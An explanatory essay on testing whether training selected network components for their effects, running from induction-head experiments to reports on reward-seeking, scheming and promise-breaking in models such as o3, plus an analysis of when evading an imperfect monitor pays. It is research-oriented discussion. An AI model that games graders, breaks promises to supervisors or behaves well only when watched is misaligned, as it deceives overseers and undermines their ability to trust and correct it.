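| c | 0.10 |
| b and c | 0.90 |

With nothing clamped, each part learns slowly until the others have grown, so the loss stays nearly flat and then drops. With b and c clamped, a initially learns about 90 times as fast, and the loss has no plateau.

The researchers used this pattern to look for the real circuit's parts. When they clamped only the previous-token head's attention, the loss still had a plateau and a sudden drop. Clamping that head's output as well reduced the length of the drop from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. When copying was the only thing left to learn, the loss fell smoothly. Further combinations led them to three subcircuits:

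- The previous-token head attends to the token before and passes its identity along.
- The induction head matches the current token to an earlier copy.
- The induction head copies the label it finds to the output.

Researchers had previously focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. Changing the task showed that copying can cause a delay of its own. More kinds of character slowed matching without making copying harder, while more labels slowed copying but not matching.

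These experiments come closer to supporting a claim about selection than ablating the finished network does. They show that improving one subcircuit lowers the loss when the others work but has little effect when they don't. The task also leaves few alternative explanations, since finding and copying the right label is the only way to do it perfectly. In ordinary text, a previous-token head could be useful for other reasons, such as joining fragments of a word that the tokeniser has split.

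According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Olsson and colleagues had earlier helped training in a similar way by building the previous-token head's contribution into the attention calculation, which let the circuit form in one layer instead of two.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the opposite kind of restriction. The training of a simplified transformer could be summarised by 19 numbers, three of which made up the induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head emerged at least as quickly as before. The head therefore did not need anything else to form first, although it might in a larger network.

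#### Ablating features during fine-tuning

Researchers can also hold activations at zero during fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compares this with ordinary ablation in a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from training text that warned against it. The author used a sparse autoencoder to find four features that were especially active when the behaviour occurred. With these features set to zero while the finished model generated text, the behaviour still occurred at a rate of 88 per cent. Fine-tuning the model with the features held at zero reduced the rate to zero, with a modest loss of coding ability.

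The author thinks other pathways made up for the missing features in the first test. Ablating the finished model would therefore have suggested that the features were irrelevant, although holding them at zero during fine-tuning may have changed what the model learned. Supporting this interpretation requires a comparison with the same fine-tuning when the features are not held at zero, because the extra training alone might have removed the behaviour. Even with that comparison, the experiment would show that the features affected learning but not why they formed.

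### Removing the examples behind a head

Another approach leaves the network alone and changes its training data. Chen, Luo and Pan looked for the examples that contributed most to a particular head. They gave each training example z a score:

score = −(slopes of the loss on z) · H⁻¹ · (slopes of f)

Here f measures how strongly the head promotes the token that an induction head should copy, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The calculation covers only the head's own weights.

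Without H, a small step of gradient descent on z increases f by the learning rate times the score, and a small step in the direction that increases f lowers the loss on z by the same amount. So if training on an example strengthens copying, stronger copying also lowers the loss on that example. This makes the score rough evidence of what training selected the head for, too.

Chen and colleagues trained four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, and studied the period when induction heads form. In the smallest model, they scored about a million examples, then repeated the training while ignoring the gradients from the top 100,000, and the head formed more slowly. Ignoring the same number of random examples made hardly any difference, and repeating the high-scoring examples made the head form sooner.

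Many of those examples were highly repetitive, such as computer code, database entries and meaningless strings of characters. A comparison set with matching repeated sequences sped up the head's formation less than the high-scoring examples did, so repetition alone did not explain the whole effect.

Removing the most repetitive tenth of examples delayed the induction head but did not prevent it from forming, and it eventually reached a similar strength. Induction heads developed even when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of examples during part of the critical period. Repetition is so common in text that removing the most repetitive tenth weakened the benefit of copying but did not eliminate it.

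The larger models could also compensate. In the 160-million-weight model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after the intervention while other heads became stronger. A researcher who tracked only that head would have overestimated the effect on copying.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the weight given to individual tokens instead of removing whole examples. In a language model with 3 million parameters, giving more weight to tokens in repeated patterns made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

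#### When two solutions have the same loss

In their second experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. A transformer could check whether the brackets are properly nested, or only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Both rules gave perfect answers on the training data, so the loss alone could not determine which one a transformer learned.

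Their theory predicts that training will favour the solution with more slack, meaning that its weights can vary more without raising the loss. They measure the lack of slack with a number called the local learning coefficient, λ. (This is not the λ of weight decay or of the grammatical penalty.) For two solutions with the same loss after n examples, the leading term in the theory gives:

odds of A over B ≈ n^(λ of B − λ of A)

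If n is 10,000 and B's coefficient is higher by 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of A. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, and Wang and Murfet hypothesise that it applies to gradient descent. They used the theory to choose which strings to emphasise, such as those that were almost properly nested. Retraining on the altered mixture changed how often the networks learned each rule.

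This matters for selected-effect functions because the two rules did equally well on the original data. If a network learned the nesting rule, its success on the training strings could not explain why it learned that rule instead of the counting rule. The explanation would be the starting weights or the amount of slack. The same may be true of a head that could track either grammatical number or how many things a word refers to, if the two rarely differ in the training text.

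### Needed for learning, or selected for an effect

If a network fails to learn an ability when a researcher blocks a component throughout training, the component was needed to learn that ability in that setting. But training may have favoured the component for an unrelated reason. Similarly, if webbing had to evolve before wings, selection would still have favoured the webbing for gliding, because flight did not yet exist.

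Even if a network can learn an ability without a particular component, that component may have developed in the full network because it contributed to the ability. Singh and colleagues' networks learned the task without Head 3 because any of the other heads could take its place. In the full network, Head 3 still probably grew because it helped to find and copy the right label.

Interventions can also change more than their target. Grammatically related words tend to stand close together, so penalizing attention between them also penalizes attention to nearby words. The suppressed BERT models did attend less to nearby words, and this may have caused part of the damage to their grammar. As with the penalty on class-selective neurons, a useful control would apply an equally strong penalty to attention between pairs of words that are just as close but have no grammatical connection.

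Saphra and colleagues acknowledge that something closely associated with grammatical attention could be responsible for their results, but say they made the penalty as specific as they could. They also found that the jump in grammatical ability followed the spike in attention even when they shifted the time of the spike. This is good evidence that the two are connected, but the attention may still have grown because it helped with short phrases.

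### Breaking the link between the effect and the loss

A better test of selection leaves the network free to form the component, but arranges the training so that the component's supposed effect no longer lowers the loss. If the component formed because of that effect, it should then form less often or not at all. The experiment has four steps:

1. State the effect that training supposedly favoured.
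2. Find the positions in the training text where that effect improves the prediction, and leave them out of the loss. The text itself stays the same.
3. Train a comparison network that leaves out the same number of positions, chosen at random.
4. See how often and how strongly the component forms in each network, starting from several sets of random weights.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, carried out most of this design for induction heads. They trained language models with the same settings as the Pythia models, including one with about a billion weights and 128 heads. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss. The model could still read these tokens, but it was not trained to predict them. The rule excluded 31.7 per cent of all tokens from the loss.

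The resulting model was much worse at copying. After 5,000 steps, the researchers tested the models on random sequences that they repeated partway through. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions of the next token:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% |
| Same number of tokens left out at random | 93.5% |
| Repeated pairs left out | 13.3% |

The random control rules out the reduced training signal as the explanation. Induction heads also became much rarer. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point gave more than 80 per cent of their attention to the token that an induction head should copy. Only one did so in the model trained without credit for repeated pairs, and it developed gradually instead of suddenly.

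This is stronger evidence than any ablation in a finished model for the claim that induction heads usually form because copying lowers the loss. The main comparison used one set of starting weights, but two further runs on different hardware and a larger model with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

#### Removing a benefit without adding a cost

The experiment removed the incentive to copy, but it also penalized copying. Suppose B followed A earlier in a text, and A now appears again. The rule leaves the next token out of the loss if it is B, but counts it if it is a token that has not followed A before. Copying what followed A before would therefore be a mistake at every counted position.

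The results show signs of this. The model became less likely to repeat natural text as training went on. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token to be copied, six lowered that token's score, compared with two in the ordinary model. Some heads could apparently still find a repetition, but they made the model less likely to continue it.

A neutral version would count just enough repetitions to make an earlier B uninformative. Suppose B follows A 5 per cent of the time in general, but 40 per cent of the time when B has already followed A in the same text. Counting a random 8 per cent of these repetitions, along with all the other continuations, would bring the rate at counted positions back to 5 per cent. Copying would then neither help nor harm on average. If induction heads still failed to form, the only plausible reason would be that copying no longer helped.

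#### Why some matching remained

Şahin and colleagues also asked why some heads still detected repetitions. One reason could be near matches, such as the same word with and without a space before it, which their rule did not exclude. A stricter version of the rule, which also excluded similar pairs, left out 52.5 per cent of tokens and reduced copying further.

The random starting weights may be another reason. The researchers took an early layer's output, which contained information about previous tokens, from a partly trained model and inserted it into a network with random weights. The highest matching score among later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and some of the heads that responded were also among the strongest matchers at the end of training. Previous-token information has other uses, so a network may learn to supply it even when copying does not help. Some later heads would then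 match repetitions slightly by chance, as a by-product.

#### An ability that did not need copying

The researchers' main interest was in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Some tasks require an answer that does not appear in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", for example, the answer is "Cairo". On 34 such tasks, the model with reduced copying averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6. When the researchers removed examples that happened to share the correct answer, the model with reduced copying scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. The ability appeared at about the same time in both models.

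Chen and colleagues concluded that induction heads drive in-context learning, because strengthening the heads improved performance on a standard measure of it and weakening them reduced performance. That measure compares the loss on tokens early and late in a text. Şahin and colleagues found that it mostly reflects copying, since its sudden improvement disappeared when they excluded tokens that copying could predict. The results are compatible if induction heads matter for learning to repeat and much less for learning to infer a new answer. Because both abilities were called "in-context learning", evidence that the heads affect one had seemed to show that they affect the other.

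#### Applying the design to agreement

The same design could test whether a head like L13 H7 in pythia-1b forms because it helps with subject-verb agreement. The researcher would train a new model on ordinary English but exclude from the loss every verb whose form depends on the subject's number. For comparison, they would train another model with an equal number of other verbs excluded from the loss. The excluded verbs would need to stay in the text because their forms also indicate whether the subject is singular or plural.

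Grammatical number also helps to predict other words, such as "it" or "they" in the next sentence. If a similar head still formed, the researcher could exclude those words too and see whether the head disappeared. Each round would test one proposed benefit. The remaining text should not make the correct verb form systematically wrong, because that would repeat the problem in the copying experiment.

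A new run cannot exactly reproduce the history of the original L13 H7, and a head with the same role might appear in another layer. The result would therefore be about what this kind of training tends to favour. If such heads formed in nearly every comparison run and almost never in runs without credit for agreement, we could reasonably infer that the original head formed because of that credit. Checkpoints from the original run could then show whether the head's growth lowered the loss on agreeing verbs.

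The island evidence on egg markings concerned what had maintained the markings, not how they first evolved, and it suggests another version of the experiment. The researcher would start from a checkpoint in which the head already exists, remove the credit for agreement and continue training. If the head shrank only when the credit was removed, agreement had been maintaining it, whatever the reason it first formed. The run might have to be long, since weight decay alone can take tens of thousands of steps to halve an unused weight.

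## Claims that training selected for reward-seeking or deception

Developers often explain a model's bad behaviour by how they trained it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim, as an expected result of training AIs to trade off competing objectives. That claim is about the behaviour's history, whereas the controlled tests that OpenAI ran with Apollo Research showed how existing models behave.

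### Three readings of one sentence

"Training gave the model a mechanism for deceiving its graders" could mean any of the following, where a grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs:

1. The mechanism now contributes to deceptive outputs.
2. Training reinforced the mechanism because it produced deceptive outputs.
3. Training reinforced the mechanism for some other reason, and it now contributes to deceptive outputs.

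A coding agent might be trained with a grader that runs tests and also reads the agent's report on its work. If suppressing the network's representation of what the grader will check makes the agent write fewer false reports, that representation currently plays a role in deception. Training selected it for deception if false reports earned reward and this strengthened the representation. But the representation might instead have been strengthened because anticipating the tests helps the agent write programs in the format they require. The false reports would then be a by-product, at least until they began to earn reward themselves.

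The readings lead to different forecasts:

| What we know about the mechanism | More training with the same grader | A new grader that catches most false reports | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its present role | No forecast | No forecast | False reports where conditions match the tests |
| Training selected it for deception | False reports spread while they pay | False reports retreat to whatever the grader still misses | False reports where the situation resembles those that paid |
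| Training selected it for something else | It persists, and false reports spread only if they start to pay | False reports decline, but the mechanism stays | False reports possible even on tasks where they never earned anything |

These are tendencies, and the last two rows overlap because a grader that penalises false reports will discourage them whatever their origin. The rows differ in what remains afterwards. A mechanism that also helps the agent write correct programs will survive the change of grader and could support deception again.

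### Steering against a representation of the grader

Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Fable 5 describes an experiment that could prompt such claims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic used linear probes, which identify directions in activation space that separate one kind of input from another. It found that the model represented training environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them for reward. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

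Digital Applied (2026), citing the card, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of grader exploitation, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed unwritten awareness of being graded, and 6 per cent were actively exploitative.

The steering result supports the claim about present role, but it needs some care because steering, like ablation, can cause spoofing. Steering with equal strength in unrelated directions shows how much of the change comes from spoofing.

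If slightly weakening a representation lowers the reward, the next updates will tend to strengthen it, as with the gate derivative. The fall in reward is therefore also evidence of what training would favour from that point on, though not of why the representation first grew.

A model that represents its grader may earn more reward because it cheats or because it understands more precisely what the task requires. Comparing how much steering reduces reward in different environments would help distinguish these explanations. If reward fell only where cheating was possible, that would point to cheating. A similar fall where the grader could not be fooled would suggest that representing the grader also helps the model without cheating.

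Training data can provide more direct evidence of a network's history. *Reward Hacking* is an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. It compares the model before and after post-training, the stages that follow its initial training on text. Cheating on tasks increased more than any other category of misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic traced at least some of the effects to specific training data that reinforced related behaviour.

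### Successive versions of o3

Researchers can also measure a tendency at several points in a training run without ablating anything. Reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, is hard to identify because graders mostly reward what developers want, so it usually looks like good behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their work, Højmark and colleagues explain how they distinguished reward-seeking from good behaviour by changing what models believed about the grader.

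Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been unreliable, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as though certain claims were true.

Teaching a model one belief wasn't enough either. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. So the documents set the grader against another authority, which was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred a feature f and the other authority preferred its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was:

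grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They began with neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each rival authority grew from the early to the late checkpoints, though the growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more deferential in general.

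They then tested honesty, using the earliest and latest checkpoints. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

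The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

Each of these measurements describes a checkpoint's behaviour at one point in training, and together they show that the tendency grew during reinforcement learning. This does not establish that it grew because it earned reward. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so remembered them more often. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the change. Training might also have favoured a broader skill, such as working out what a task demands, and produced sensitivity to graders as a side effect. In Sober's terms, there would then be selection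 of reward-seeking without selection for it.

Redwood Research trained two open models to exploit their graders. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the trained version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Rewarding exploits therefore seems to encourage a wider concern with graders. To be more confident, one would want a third version of each model with the same amount of reinforcement learning in environments that offer no exploits.

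The o3 trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Perhaps Olmo's training rewarded thinking about the grader less, which would fit an explanation by selection. The method may also work less well on Olmo.

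### Why a trait spreads

We can connect the two notions of function by defining a mechanism's influence and then asking what changes it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a definition of this kind. A cognitive pattern is a computation that affects a model's actions. Its influence is the degree to which it is counterfactually responsible for those actions, and selection increases or decreases that influence. An ablation could estimate the influence at one moment, but explaining a change in it requires knowing how the pattern affected reward.

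In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They want a common basis for testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject, and they checked the framework against several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, with fixed computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

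Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. If a model makes 10,000 practice attempts spread over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them has about 1,000 attempts in which to develop. If the same attempts are spread over 1,000 environments, the trick has ten. Reasoning about the grader can develop over all 10,000 attempts in both cases, as long as what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

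An earlier online essay, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar prediction with a toy model. It divides responses into those that reason about reward and those that don't, and assigns each kind its own skill level. Training makes the more successful kind more common, and each skill improves faster the more the network uses it. Reward-seeking can become dominant because it starts out more successful, or because it improves quickly enough to catch up. In the toy model, sufficiently varied training can produce this result even if reward-seeking was initially very rare. The essay warns against taking the details too seriously, since the toy model assumes, for instance, that skill gained on a task without reasoning about reward doesn't carry over to responses that do reason about it.

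One commenter on the essay points out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably generalises well too. Varied training should favour any broadly useful skill. If reward-seeking did spread under varied training, its breadth might explain why training favoured it over narrower tricks, but one would still have to show that some of its advantage came from deceiving graders.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues for a pressure towards deception from the incentives alone. An agent earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule. In simplified form, breaking the rule pays when:

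extra reward from breaking the rule > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, breaking a rule raises the chance of success from 60 to 90 per cent, and being detected carries a penalty of 2. Breaking the rule then gives a higher average reward than obeying it if the chance of detection is below 15 per cent. At 10 per cent, an agent that breaks the rule averages 0.7, compared with 0.6 for one that obeys. An agent does better still if it breaks the rule only where detection is unlikely, and one that learns to do so has been selected for evading the monitor.

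Baum's analysis shows which behaviour the rewards favour, but a particular model may not have learned it, because training can reinforce rule-breaking only if the model first breaks the rule often enough. The analysis still offers a forecast of what training would select for, based only on the rewards and the monitor's error rate, without access to the network.

### When the present role is enough

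People who supervise a deployed model may reasonably care little whether training selected for reward-seeking or deception. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, lists questions that overseers would like to answer, including whether a model has an objective it would not admit to, and whether it is exploiting the reward on a particular input or trying to solve the task. All the listed questions concern what the model does now. An alarm that detects a model planning to fool its grader is equally useful whether training selected for such plans or produced them by accident.

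The point also applies, in principle, to forecasts. Someone who knew everything about the present model and the planned training would not need to know the model's training history to predict the result. Further training starts from the current weights, so two models with identical weights will respond in the same way to the same further training, apart from chance and any running averages the optimiser has kept.

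This seems right, but nobody knows a large model that well. A developer has results from some tests on some inputs, and the training history is further evidence about what the tests did not cover. That evidence may be of very little use in deciding whether to block an output today. It is more useful when the decision depends on untested behaviour or on a model that does not exist yet.

### When history changes the forecast

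Suppose two models pass the same honesty monitor, but one developer used the monitor's verdicts as penalties during training and the other kept the monitor out of training. Suppose also that 10 per cent of models of each kind are deceptive, and that honest models pass 99 per cent of the time. Deceptive models pass 90 per cent of the time if they were trained against the monitor and 20 per cent if they were not. The probability that a model that passes is deceptive is then about 9 per cent in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. These numbers are invented, but Baum gives a reason to expect a difference in this direction. An agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training.

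Training history also matters for whether a repair will last. A developer might suppress a representation that contributes to deception, or fine-tune the model with the relevant features held at zero, and then resume reinforcement learning with the old rewards. If deception still increases reward, training will tend to restore the representation or produce another mechanism with the same effect. If the representation developed for a non-deceptive function and deception never increased reward, the representation may return, but there is less reason to expect deception to return with it.

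Changing the rewards addresses the cause more directly. In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that incentivise misaligned behaviour, along with more alignment training. Removing an environment should help if the behaviour spread because that environment rewarded it. It will do much less if the model learned the mechanism elsewhere in training and only displayed it in that environment, so it is worth finding out which happened before rebuilding the training set.

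Knowing where training rewarded deception helps a tester decide where to look first in new situations, but it cannot settle every question about motives. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. The second has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect it. If the two behave identically throughout training, they earn identical rewards, so even a complete record of those rewards would not show which motive a model had acquired. The same problem arises with a head that could track either grammatical number or the number of things, in a text where the two always agree.

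The case for studying selection is strongest for models that have not yet been trained, because they have no weights to ablate. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research says it has made evaluations of current models its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now mainly studies how trends such as longer reinforcement learning tasks shape behaviour. A component's role in one network may have no counterpart in the next. An estimate of how much reward a behaviour earns can carry over if the environments and graders are similar, and the Olmo 3 result shows why this similarity needs to be checked.
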